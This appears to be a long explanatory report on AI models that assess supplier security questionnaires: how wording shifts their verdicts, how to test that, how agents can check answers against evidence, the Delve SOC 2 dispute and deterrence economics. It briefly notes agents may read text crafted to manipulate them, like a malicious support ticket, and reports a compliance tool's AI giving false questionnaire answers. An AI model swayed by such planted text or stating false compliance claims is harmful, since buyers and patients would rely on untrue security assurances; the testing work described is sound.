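How often wording changes the verdict depends mainly on how close the cases are to the point where the decision changes. Suppose a flattering rewrite lowers the risk rating a model gives every supplier by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 10, and a hospital passes any supplier rated below 3. Only suppliers rated from 3 to just under 3.4 will change from fail to pass. That is 20% of suppliers if the ratings are spread evenly between 2 and 4, but only 4% if they are spread evenly between 0 and 10, even though the model is equally sensitive to wording in both cases.

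In the résumé experiment, each candidate effectively had to beat the other, and their scores were often close. But most complaints were probably far from qualifying for compensation, and Priest told the models in their instructions that only about 3% of complaints end with it. Huang and Zhang (2026) found a similar pattern in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, where users disputing a model's answer had several times more effect when the model had been nearly undecided.

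The share of cases that pass also limits the flip rate. GPT-4o-mini awarded compensation in 8.6% of decisions. If it had picked those cases at random, two versions of a complaint would have differed in

2 × 0.086 × 0.914 = 15.7%

of cases. The observed 3.8% is about a quarter of that. When two candidates are equally likely to win and never tie, random decisions differ half the time, so the résumé figures are more than half of what pure chance would produce. The models in the résumé experiment still look less stable after this correction, but the difference is smaller than the raw percentages imply. They were also small, with between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and a supplier assessment would normally use a stronger one.

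One recent experiment found both high and low flip rates for the same set of texts. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each of 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Six models separately reviewed every version and scored it from 1 to 10, and the team counted scores above 4.5 as acceptance.

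| Reviewer | Average score, confident | Average score, cautious | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.7 | 4.5 | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.1 | 5.3 | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 7.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

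Confident wording raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 0.4. But Gemma 3's decision changed on only 0.2% of papers, compared with 23.8% for Claude, because Gemma 3 scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold. A buyer who looked only at how often decisions changed would wrongly conclude that confident wording had no effect on Gemma 3.

Nearly all of Claude's flips favoured the confident version, so it was responding to confidence. Gemini's flips went both ways, and most were probably random, since its scores also varied the most when it reviewed the same paper repeatedly, with a standard deviation of 1.24 points against 0.49 for Claude.

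### Cautious answers may lose the most

In the same experiment, cautious wording lowered scores more than confident wording raised them. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added cautious phrases to the confident versions, scores fell for all three models they tested. Removing emphatic words had a clear effect only on Claude.

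The cautious versions were extreme, with 13.6 cautious expressions per 1,000 words compared with 1.5 in the originals, so ordinary differences between writers should matter less. The pattern is still worrying for questionnaires, because an engineer who writes "as far as we know, we have reviewed all the accounts" may score lower than a sales engineer who writes "we review all accounts".

It is debatable whether the assessor should ignore this difference. "As far as we know" could be a habit of speech, or it could mean that nobody has checked, which is a fact about the supplier that the buyer should ask about. The word "clearly" adds no such information about the supplier.

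Wording from parties other than the supplier may also change the verdict. Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026) found in *Same Facts, Different Decision* that comments from outsiders flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions without adding any facts. Their defence has the model decide again without those comments and uses the second decision.

### How to run a wording test

A buyer can measure how much wording affects its own assessor model's verdicts without knowing the correct verdict for any supplier. Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They change an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and check whether the output responds as expected. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 such tests on three language models, using 36 kinds of change.

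For a supplier questionnaire, the test has six steps:

1. Take real answers from about 50 suppliers whose ratings are near the pass mark, and from some whose ratings are far from it.
2. Have a model rewrite each set of answers in several styles, such as plain, promotional, long, and weaknesses first.
3. Have a different model or a person reject every rewrite that changed a fact.
4. Score each version in a new conversation, with the same instructions and rubric as in a real assessment.
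5. Score one of the versions a second time without changing anything.
6. Change an important fact in some of the answers and score them again.

Two or more models should do the rewriting, because a buyer who used only one could easily miss most of the effect of wording. In Priest's experiment, the choice between two rewriting models accounted for about 47% of the variation in Jev's probability of compensation for a complaint, while the styles of the imagined writers accounted for less than 2%.

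*How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) gives a rule for deciding whether a rewrite has changed a fact. The checker imagines all the evidence that could exist and asks whether any of it would support only one version. Changing "20% better" to "20.0001% better" fails this test. So would changing "we plan to review the support tool" to "we review the support tool", because a record with no reviews would support only the original.

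The check has to work in both directions, so that each version follows from the other. Suppose the rewritten inventory answer still gives the 85% coverage figure but drops the admission that staff update the list by hand. Everything in the rewrite follows from the original, so a check in that direction alone would accept it. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) estimates the probability that each version follows from the other and uses the lower of the two.

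No automatic check for changed facts will be perfect. Priest had two models look for them, and they caught 98 to 99% of the changes he made on purpose. But on the ordinary rewrites, one model flagged 3.3% and the other 11.7%, and they seldom flagged the same ones. So a person should read the pairs with different verdicts and some of the others. Removing the flagged rewrites made little difference in Priest's data. GPT-4o-mini's flip rate on the complaints he checked fell from 5.0% to 4.7%.

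**Scoring the versions.** The model should see each version separately. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found that the order of two résumés significantly affected which one a model chose, and that numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than a pass or fail. A buyer who normally asks only for a verdict should therefore ask for a score too, at least during the test.

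Scoring the same version twice shows how often the verdict changes by chance. This step is necessary even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to make a model's output as repeatable as possible, because *PolicyGuard* (2026) reports that repeated requests can still produce different decisions. The buyer then calculates:

flip rate = pairs with different verdicts / all pairs

excess flip rate = flip rate − flip rate for identical text

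mean shift = average of (score of rewritten version − score of comparison version)

A model that approves everyone has a flip rate of zero, so the test also changes facts that should affect the verdict if the model is working. These changes serve as a positive control. When Sadhu and colleagues tampered with the rules given to Llama Guard 3, the model changed only 1.3% of its verdicts. But it answered "compliant" so often that only 1.9% would have differed even if the verdicts before and after the tampering had been unrelated.

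High agreement can be equally misleading when nearly every answer receives the same verdict. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini judge the safety of reworded financial and other advice. Its verdicts agreed 98.9% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.13. It rated almost everything safe, so the agreement showed little about whether it could consistently recognise unsafe advice.

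The buyer can test its own rubric in the same way, by rewording the requirements and leaving the answers alone. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) ran this test on models that judge whether AI agents have acted safely. Rewording the policy without changing its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, on top of the random changes. For three of the four small models, the most disruptive edit was moving the exceptions into their own section at the start. As a positive control, the study replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, which changed 32 to 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no changes beyond the random ones, so buyers who use a stronger model may find a smaller problem.

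The wording test can't reveal a false answer, because every version repeats the same false facts.

### An example with 50 suppliers

Suppose the hospital group tests 50 suppliers whose risk ratings are between 2 and 4, and that any rating below 3 is a pass. A model writes a plain and a promotional version of each supplier's answers, and an analyst has the model redo any version that fails the fact check. All the numbers here are invented.

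| | Promotional version passes | Promotional version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain version passes | 21 | 2 |
| Plain version fails | 11 | 16 |

The verdict changes for 13 of the 50 suppliers, a flip rate of 26%. When the hospital scores the plain versions a second time, five verdicts change, or 10%. The excess flip rate is therefore 16 percentage points.

With only 50 suppliers tested, the true flip rate for suppliers this close to the pass mark could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 40%. The direction of the effect is clearer, because 11 of the 13 flips favour the promotional version. If promotional wording made no difference on average, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time.

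The average risk rating is 3.1 for the plain versions and 2.7 for the promotional ones, a mean shift of −0.4. If the standard deviation of the individual shifts is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval for the mean shift is about −0.54 to −0.26. The mean shift is a more precise measure than the flip rate because every supplier contributes to it, including those whose verdict stays the same.

For the positive control, the analyst takes the 23 suppliers that passed with plain wording and changes one fact in each. For example, a supplier that said it reviewed its access list three months ago now says three years ago. The average rating rises by 2.4 points, six times the effect of promotional wording, and 21 of the 23 suppliers fail, so the model is clearly using the facts. If only four had failed, the hospital would have needed to fix the model's judgement before addressing style.

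The 26% applies only to suppliers near the pass mark. Suppose 80 of the hospital's 400 suppliers are this close to it, and the other 320 have a flip rate of 1%. The overall flip rate is then:

(80 × 0.26 + 320 × 0.01) / 400 = 6%

A software seller could truthfully cite the 6% and a critic the 26%, but the hospital needs both figures and the mean shift to decide what to do.

For 44 of the 50 suppliers in the test, the plain and promotional ratings are within one point of each other. The hospital could therefore accept the model's verdict when a rating is more than one point from the pass mark, and have a person review the remaining 80 of its 400 suppliers.

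### Rewriting every answer in one style

One remedy is to have a model rewrite every supplier's answers in the same plain style before scoring them. Priest tried this with 500 complaints, each in all 36 styles. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each version to be plain, neutral, polite and in chronological order before making its decision.

The average advantage of college-educated over high-school styles fell by 94%, and the advantage of high-status over low-status styles fell by 87%. The model remained almost as sensitive to the facts as before. A smaller repeat with 100 complaints was too imprecise to confirm these reductions.

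Individual decisions did not become noticeably steadier. On a scale where no action is 0 and compensation is 2, the average difference between two versions of the same complaint fell from 0.147 to 0.138, a drop that could be due to chance. Priest suggests that this is because the standardised text is a new paraphrase, so two versions of a complaint become two slightly different plain texts, which the model can still treat differently.

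Standardising also introduced new problems. With Jev, it reversed two of the group differences, so that younger and less educated styles did slightly better. At least one of the two fact-checking models flagged a significant change in 6.5% of the standardised texts.

For a supplier assessment, this remedy is most useful when the buyer is concerned about fairness between groups, such as large suppliers with professional writers and small ones without. It does little for a single supplier close to the pass mark. A buyer who uses it should keep the original answers on file and repeat the wording test with the standardising step included.

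### Extracting the facts before scoring

The buyer can instead have a model copy the facts into fixed fields and let ordinary software apply the rules. For the software inventory, the fields might be "coverage: 85%", "updates: by hand" and "time between updates: not stated". As with the rubric, the phrase "comprehensive control" has no effect.

Software that decides only from extracted fields gives the same verdict whenever the fields are the same. Chen and Xiao included a simple program that looked for the required skills, tasks and years of experience in each résumé. Its flip rate was zero, but only because they had kept those phrases in every version. Real suppliers use different words for the same thing, so a model has to extract the fields, and its output may depend on the wording too.

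*Text2NGAC* (2026) tested how wording affects a model's reading of written rules about who may access what. The model extracted the person, action and resource from each sentence and from a paraphrase of it. Its output matched the expected answer much less often for the paraphrases. About half of the drop came from strict scoring that rejected harmless synonyms, and the rest from real extraction errors.

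Extraction therefore doesn't remove the effect of wording, and there is no direct evidence of how much it would lower the flip rate for security answers. Its main advantage is that a reviewer can easily compare each field with the supplier's sentence.

The buyer can avoid much of the extraction by asking for the fields directly, as the checkable questions described earlier do. A supplier that has to enter a date and a number of accounts has little room for flattering language. More precise requirements may also help, because they leave the model less to interpret. In *PolicyGuard*, models checked confidentiality agreements against a company's policies, and adding a tighter version of each rule raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%. The experiment did not measure sensitivity to wording.

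### Averaging several scores

Averaging repeated scores of the same text reduces random variation. If the runs are independent and one score has a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* scores has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For Gemini 3.5 Flash in the peer-review experiment, averaging five reviews would reduce the standard deviation from 1.24 points to about 0.55, which should prevent many of the random flips.

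Repeating a review doesn't remove a consistent preference for a style or consistent leniency. Five reviews by Claude Sonnet 4.6 would have a standard deviation of only 0.22, but the confidently worded version would still score about 0.4 points higher on average.

Priest therefore also had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each complaint in three styles (plain, formal and simple everyday), decide each version separately, and average the results. The differences between versions of the same complaint shrank by 18%, partly because any average of three decisions varies less than a single one. With Jev, averaging over the three styles also removed the reversed group differences that a single style had produced.

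The effect on decisions was small. When the decision to pay compensation was made by majority across the three styles, GPT-4o-mini's flip rate went from 4.1% to 3.6%, a change that could be chance. Averaging makes each score steadier, but a small change in wording can still move a supplier with an average of 2.98 across the pass mark.

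## Checking answers against evidence

The hospital had to look beyond the questionnaire to find the supplier's two forgotten accounts. It could ask for documents, read records directly from the supplier's systems, observe the supplier from outside, interview its staff, or repeat the access review.

AI agents (language models that can operate other software) can now do much of this work. Grigera Naón reports that Petual, a start-up whose AI tools help companies with Sarbanes-Oxley compliance, says more than 50 public companies use its software. But altered evidence can mislead an agent, so the buyer needs to know who could have changed the evidence before the agent read it.

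### Documents from the supplier

Suppose the supplier sends the form that its engineer signed in March, which covers only the main product. An agent can compare the form with the supplier's list of systems that hold customer data and notice that the list includes the support tool but the form doesn't. It can make such comparisons across forty documents in minutes, and look for totals that don't add up and signatures dated after the signer had left the company.

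This works only when the documents overlap. If the supplier also left the support tool off its list of systems, the agent has nothing to compare.

Anyone at the supplier who handles a document can alter it or write a new one. Language models have made this easier because they can write a year of plausible, consistent meeting minutes. The hospital can reduce the risk by getting each document directly from whoever wrote it. For example, a security testing firm can send its report straight to the hospital if the supplier agrees.

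### Records read from the system

The supplier could instead give the hospital's agent a read-only account on the support tool. The agent would download the list of users, compare it with the list of current employees, and find the two forgotten accounts within seconds. It could check every account rather than a sample, and repeat the check every night.

An administrator at the supplier could still delete records before the agent reads them, hide part of the system from the agent's account, or connect the agent to a test copy. A hospital employee can detect a test copy by changing a phone number in the live product and seeing whether the agent finds the new number. This doesn't rule out deleted records or hidden parts of the system.

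Reading the system today shows little about its past. If the supplier closed the two accounts last night, the list will look clean even if nobody reviewed it in March. The agent also can't report on systems it isn't connected to. Its access creates risks too, because it can see personal data and may read text written to manipulate language models, such as a malicious support ticket from a customer.

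### Observation from outside

An agent can check a supplier's questionnaire answers from outside by scanning its web and mail servers, reading its public documentation and searching for breach notices. If a supplier says its network has no remote access but its website has a login page for remote staff, the supplier should explain the discrepancy.

The supplier has less control over what a scan of its public systems finds than over its own documents, though it can clean up those systems if it expects the scan. The scan also doesn't reveal internal practices such as access reviews. The hospital should get written permission before its agent does more than look, since trying passwords on another company's system can be a crime.

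### Interviews

An interview is most useful when the hospital speaks to the person who did the work. The sales engineer could only repeat what a colleague had told him, while the engineer who did the March review could have explained in a minute which systems it left out and why.

An agent can interview twenty employees at once, ask for details when an answer is vague, and compare the transcripts. But the supplier may choose which employees are interviewed and coach them, and in a text chat an employee can paste in answers from another language model. For important controls, a live call in which the engineer shares her screen and repeats part of the review is harder to fake. Even an honest interviewee can only describe what she knows, and she might not have known that the support tool existed.

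### Repeating the control

The hospital can also repeat a control or test it directly. For an access review, it takes the full list of accounts, decides which ones the supplier should have closed, and compares its decisions with what the supplier did. For backups, it picks a file and asks the supplier to restore it. To test multi-factor authentication, it tries to log in to its own test account with only a password.

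An agent can repeat an access review for thousands of accounts, but the result depends on the lists it receives. If the supplier's list of former employees is incomplete, the agent will treat some former employees' accounts as legitimate. The hospital can partly correct for this by searching its own email archive for the names of supplier staff who have answered its support requests. It can then ask which of them have left and check their accounts.

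A failed check is usually more informative than a successful one. If the supplier can't restore a file, its backups have a problem, but restoring one file doesn't show that it can restore the others.

### How many answers to check

Few buyers can check every answer, so they check a sample. If a share *q* of a large set of answers is false and the buyer checks *n* of them at random, then:

P(finding at least one false answer) = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

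If 10% of the answers are false, each check has a 90% chance of landing on a true one. The chance that 22 checks all do so is 0.9²², or about 10%, so the buyer has a 90% chance of finding at least one false answer. The number of checks grows quickly as false answers become rarer:

| Share of answers that are false | Checks for a 90% chance of finding one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
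| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

For a short form, the calculation changes slightly because each check leaves fewer answers to choose from. Suppose 3 of 18 answers are false and the buyer checks 5. The chance of missing all three is:

(15/18) × (14/17) × (13/16) × (12/15) × (11/14) ≈ 0.35

The buyer therefore has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the three false answers, but only about a 1% chance of finding all three. A buyer who finds one should therefore check the rest of the form instead of just asking the supplier to correct it.

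A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may seem. If 5% of the answers were false, a random sample of 22 would still contain no false answers 32% of the time.

The formula also assumes that every check of a false answer exposes it. If document checks expose only half of the false answers they cover, the chance of finding one with 22 checks falls from 90% to 68%. The buyer would need 45 checks to get back to 90%, so a few thorough checks can be more useful than many superficial ones.

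Random checks across all suppliers also show how often a yes is false. If the hospital checks 100 randomly chosen yeses about access reviews and finds that 35 are false, probably between 26% and 45% of all such yeses are false. The hospital can use this range to judge how far to trust the next yes, even from a supplier it has never checked.

### Which answers to check

Random checks are as likely to cover a question about visitor badges as one about backups. The buyer should instead set priorities by how likely each answer is to be false and how much damage it would do if it were. If an answer has a 10% chance of being false and would then cost the buyer $500,000, the expected loss is $50,000. The expected loss is only $1,000 for an answer that has a 50% chance of being false and would then cost $2,000.

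Suppose the hospital marks 6 of the 18 answers as the riskiest. The table shows how its chance of finding at least one of the three false answers with five checks depends on how well it judged the risk.

| False answers among the six riskiest | Five checks from all 18 | Five checks from the six riskiest | Four from the six riskiest, one from the other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 65% | 100% | 94% |
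| 1 of 3 | 65% | 83% | 72% |
| None | 65% | 0% | 25% |

If the hospital judges risk well, checking the answers it considers riskiest is much better than checking answers at random. If it judges risk badly, checking only those answers may find nothing. The mixed sample does slightly worse when the hospital's judgment is good, in order to avoid the worst result when it is bad.

All these figures hold only if the supplier doesn't know which answers the hospital will check. A supplier that knows the five in advance can make sure those are true and lie on the rest, and the hospital would then have no chance of finding a false answer. The supplier might also do an access review the day before the check and present it as routine.

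The hospital should therefore collect the completed and signed form first, then choose which answers to check, and give the supplier little time to produce the evidence. It should choose at random from the risky answers. If it always checks the same five controls, suppliers will learn which ones, and if it asks a language model to pick the riskiest answers, a supplier can ask the same model and probably get a similar list. Within each control, the hospital, not the supplier, should also pick the accounts or backup files to examine.

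### SOC 2 reports and the Delve case

Many buyers rely on an outside auditor's checks instead of doing their own. A SOC 2 report gives an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls over security and, if the company includes them, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only licensed accounting firms can issue these reports, as the compliance software company Secureframe explains. For a Type II report, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of time.

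A SOC 2 report includes the company's own description of its systems and its signed statement that the description is accurate. The auditor supplies the tests, the results and the opinion. A buyer who has a model summarise the report should tell it to keep the two parts separate, or the summary may present the company's claims as the auditor's findings.

In 2026, a dispute over Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining such reports, raised the question of how independent the auditor's role is. Two MIT dropouts founded Delve in 2023, and its valuation reached $300 million, according to *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

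An anonymous author from one of Delve's customers, DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking compliance. The accusation rests partly on the author's experience as a customer and partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of customers' reports. The main allegations are:

- Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions before the auditors saw any evidence. Some drafts already contained test results and a final verdict although the customer had not yet described its company.
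- Of 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak, 493 contained the same sentence about endpoint security.
- All 259 Type II reports gave the same reason for not testing a control on staff changes, which was that no significant changes had occurred.
- Customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place.
- Most of the "integrations" that should have read records from customers' systems only stored screenshots that customers took themselves.

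DeepDelver also reports that when buyers sent security questionnaires, Delve's AI tool answered about 70% of the questions from the customer's policies, which were ready-made and partly untrue. Its answers included a false claim that the customer had undergone a 200-hour penetration test, a simulated attack by hired testers. By the author's own account, the customer noticed and kept quiet.

In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, Delve denied faking reports or evidence. It said its software gives auditors access to the evidence and gives customers a draft report to edit. According to Delve, independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It said the similar wording was a normal result of standard frameworks, and that the ready-made documents were templates customers were responsible for changing. It also claimed to have more than 120 automated integrations.

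Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later apologised to customers in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He offered free re-audits and penetration tests, halted any automation involved in audit work, and said Delve had removed some audit firms from its network. He also called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with selective screenshots, and said an attacker had bought Delve's product under false pretences to steal the data.

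Both sides agree that Delve's software produced draft reports with heavily overlapping wording. The identical results on staff changes almost certainly came from a template. Even if each company had a 90% chance of no significant staff changes, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than one in a billion, assuming the companies were independent. But a template in a draft also fits Delve's account if the auditors then did their own tests and corrected the text. DeepDelver alleges that they simply signed. The leaked drafts can't show which account is right, but the auditors' working papers and the final reports could.

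Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive said it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down, according to Hills in *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x among the customers that said publicly they were moving to competitors. These business decisions don't establish that the allegations are true.

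The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, has posted a notice that it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It says it will act against any members who failed to follow professional standards, and that it helps government regulators deal with unlicensed firms. No official finding against Delve or its auditors appears to be public.

A supplier with a doubtful audit report may still have good security. Scape, a Delve customer, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls exist and operate independently of Delve. If an auditor would have signed the same report whether or not the controls existed, the report should not change a buyer's opinion of the supplier's security. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) also warns that liability for flawed certifications may fall on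 the companies that relied on them.

The AICPA has also changed how accountants review each other's SOC 2 work. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reviewing one engagement is often not enough. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as an unreasonably short timetable, may compare several engagements, often about five, from different partners. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest that the firm did not adapt its work to each client.

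A reviewer needs to see at least two copied reports to detect copying. If half of a firm's reports came from one template, five random picks would include at least two from that template about 81% of the time. A hospital with many suppliers can check for copying by having a model compare all the SOC 2 reports it holds from one audit firm. The model should compare the auditor's tests and results, since descriptions of standard controls may be similar for innocent reasons.

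### Signed logs

Some technical evidence makes later tampering easy to detect, so the buyer needs to trust fewer people. The simplest kind is a signed log. Each time someone opens customer data or closes an account, the software adds an entry. It then calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, from the new entry and the previous hash:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an entry from March changes every later hash. The software signs the latest hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

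The signature alone offers little protection if the supplier holds the secret key, because the supplier could rewrite the whole log and sign it again. The hospital guards against this by collecting the latest hash every day. If the supplier then alters an older entry, its log will no longer match the hashes the hospital has kept.

This proves that nobody changed the entries after the hospital received the hash, but not that they were true at the time or that the software recorded every event. A log of the main product would also omit the support tool. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for AI agents, reports that no standard format for audit logs has been widely adopted, so comparing logs from many suppliers takes extra work.

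### Tests inside trusted hardware

Trusted hardware can show which program produced a result. A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a computer that protects a program and its data even from the computer's own operating system. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it started. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes three checks for anyone who receives one:

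1. The signature must trace back to the maker of the processor.
2. The fingerprint of the program must match the version that the recipient approved.
3. The attestation must include a new random number that the recipient sent, so that nobody can reuse an old attestation.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this technique to test an AI model when neither its developer nor the auditor wants to reveal anything to the other. The developer sends the encrypted model to the trusted hardware, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The hardware runs the test and publishes the result with an attestation that ties it to the fingerprints of the model, the program and the questions. When someone later uses the model, the hardware checks that its fingerprint matches the tested model's.

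Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on tests of knowledge, summarising and toxic responses. Processing 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments) cost $5.80 on the protected processor, $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection, and $0.12 on a graphics processor, the usual hardware for AI. The protected processor therefore cost about 48 times as much to use as the graphics processor. The team expects protected graphics processors to reduce this to about five times as much. The protected processor was also slow, producing fewer than two tokens a second, so a 1,000-token explanation of a verdict would take about nine minutes.

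They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed model scored 51.4% on the knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full model. Hardware attestation can show that a compressed model came from a particular full model, but not that the two behave alike.

Large models are harder to test in this way. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that running them entirely inside trusted hardware is impractical because memory is limited and performance is slow. Google and Amazon rent out trusted hardware, but *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that their main services for using AI models, Vertex AI and Bedrock, don't offer customers its protection through their APIs. A hospital that runs its assessor model through one of these services can't get an attestation to show suppliers which model judged them.

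Attestation can prove that a program is running unmodified on a machine that the recipient can't inspect, as *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains. It doesn't prove that the program received true data. Suppose the hospital writes a program that counts former employees' accounts, and the supplier runs it in trusted hardware on an access list from which someone has deleted the two rows for those accounts. The hardware will correctly attest that the program found none. For the deletion to be detectable, the support tool itself would have to sign the list when it exports it.

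The recipient also has to trust the maker of the hardware, which was Amazon in the experiment. Researchers have found several ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from different makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. But one broken system would then be enough to leak the secret model or test questions.

### Machine-checked proofs

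A machine-checked proof can establish that a program has a certain property in every possible case, whereas a test covers only the cases that somebody tried. The supplier writes the property in a formal language. For the support tool, it might be:

for every user u and record r: canOpen(u, r) → approved(u, r)

Suppose a buyer wants proof that any user who can open a record has approval to do so. A person or a language model writes the proof, and a small program called a proof checker verifies each step. The buyer doesn't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. The buyer can also run the checker itself, so the supplier can't fake the result.

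The proof applies only to the property as written and the assumptions behind it. If "approved" means approved at any time in the past, the two former employees satisfy the rule, and the proof is valid even though their accounts are still open. Someone at the hospital has to read the definition and notice this. The supplier might also run a different version of the software from the one in the proof, though an attestation from trusted hardware could show that the versions match.

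Zero-knowledge proofs let a supplier prove that it performed a calculation correctly without revealing the data, such as its full list of employees. According to Schnabl and colleagues, these proofs are still orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation for AI models, which is one reason to use trusted hardware instead.

Neither kind of proof can show that an engineer looked at the access list in March, because that is a past event. The hospital still needs a record from the time or an account from someone who was there.

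## Making false answers costly

Checking some answers can also improve the ones that go unchecked. If suppliers know that the buyer might check any answer, and that they would be penalized for a false one, some will tell the truth throughout the form.

### When overstating pays

Suppose a supplier can win a contract only by claiming to do access reviews that it doesn't do, and the contract would bring it a gain of $200,000. If it cares only about money, it will lie when:

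gain > chance of detection × penalty

To make lying unprofitable on average, the penalty has to exceed $4 million if the chance of detection is 5%, but only $500,000 if the chance is 40%.

Those figures assume that the supplier keeps its gain even if the buyer finds out. If the buyer cancels the contract before the supplier has earned anything, the penalty can be a little lower:

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the supplier keeps the gain | Penalty needed if it loses the gain |
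|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $19.8 million |
| 5% | $4 million | $3.8 million |
| 13% | $1.54 million | $1.34 million |
| 40% | $500,000 | $300,000 |

The hospital group could reach 13% with modest effort. In the earlier example of a form with three false answers, checking five answers at random had about a 65% chance of finding a false one. If the group did this for one supplier in five, it would catch such a supplier about 13% of the time.

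A supplier usually gains much less from a false answer than the price of the contract. One that charges $200,000 and makes a 10% profit gains $20,000, plus whatever it saves by not doing the reviews. Even so, few private buyers can threaten a penalty many times larger than the gain, and American and British courts often refuse to enforce contract clauses whose main purpose is to punish. A buyer can usually deter false answers more effectively by raising the chance of detection than by raising the penalty.

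### What the formula leaves out

The hospital's supplier gave a misleading answer because its sales engineer didn't know about the support tool. A penalty can't deter people from giving answers they don't know are false, but it can give a company a reason to check. Suppose a careful check of the form costs the supplier $5,000 in staff time and cuts the chance of a false answer from 10% to 1%. With a 40% chance of detection, the check pays for itself if the penalty is above about $139,000. With a 5% chance, the penalty has to be above about $1.1 million.

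Punishing every error, though, may lead careful suppliers to charge more, answer vaguely or not bid, because they will occasionally be wrong too. The False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government, therefore covers only false claims that a company makes knowingly. It counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge, so a contractor can't protect itself by not checking whether its claims are true.

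Lost reputation adds to the penalty if other customers hear about the lie. Several customers of Delve, the compliance start-up, said publicly that they were leaving and did not wait for an official finding. A buyer that quietly drops a dishonest supplier does not damage the supplier's reputation.

Some firms can't pay large penalties. A $4 million penalty deters a company with $1 million in assets no more than a $1 million penalty does, so if the company would gain $200,000 by lying, the chance of detection has to be at least 20% to deter it. The buyer can also hold back part of the payment until it has checked the answers, or require insurance that would pay out even if the supplier lied on its insurance application.

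The person who writes the answer may also have different interests from the company. A salesman who earns a commission this year may have left by the time anyone discovers a false answer. Requiring a senior manager to sign the form helps a little, because someone with more to lose then has a reason to ask whether the answers are true.

Finally, the respondent acts on the chance of detection it perceives, so secret checks do not deter it. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, in which letters threatening an audit significantly affected the income people reported themselves. The letters had no effect on income that employers and banks had already reported to the tax office, for which evasion was already close to zero.

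### Defence contractors who scored themselves

American defence contracting is probably the best test of self-scoring with heavy penalties. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, buys from about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Since 2016 the department has required contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information to meet the 110 security requirements in SP 800-171, a document from the standards agency NIST.

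Federal Register's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020) sets out three depths of assessment. The contractor does the Basic assessment itself, and government assessors do the Medium and High ones. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) assigns "Low" confidence to every Basic score because the contractor generated it.

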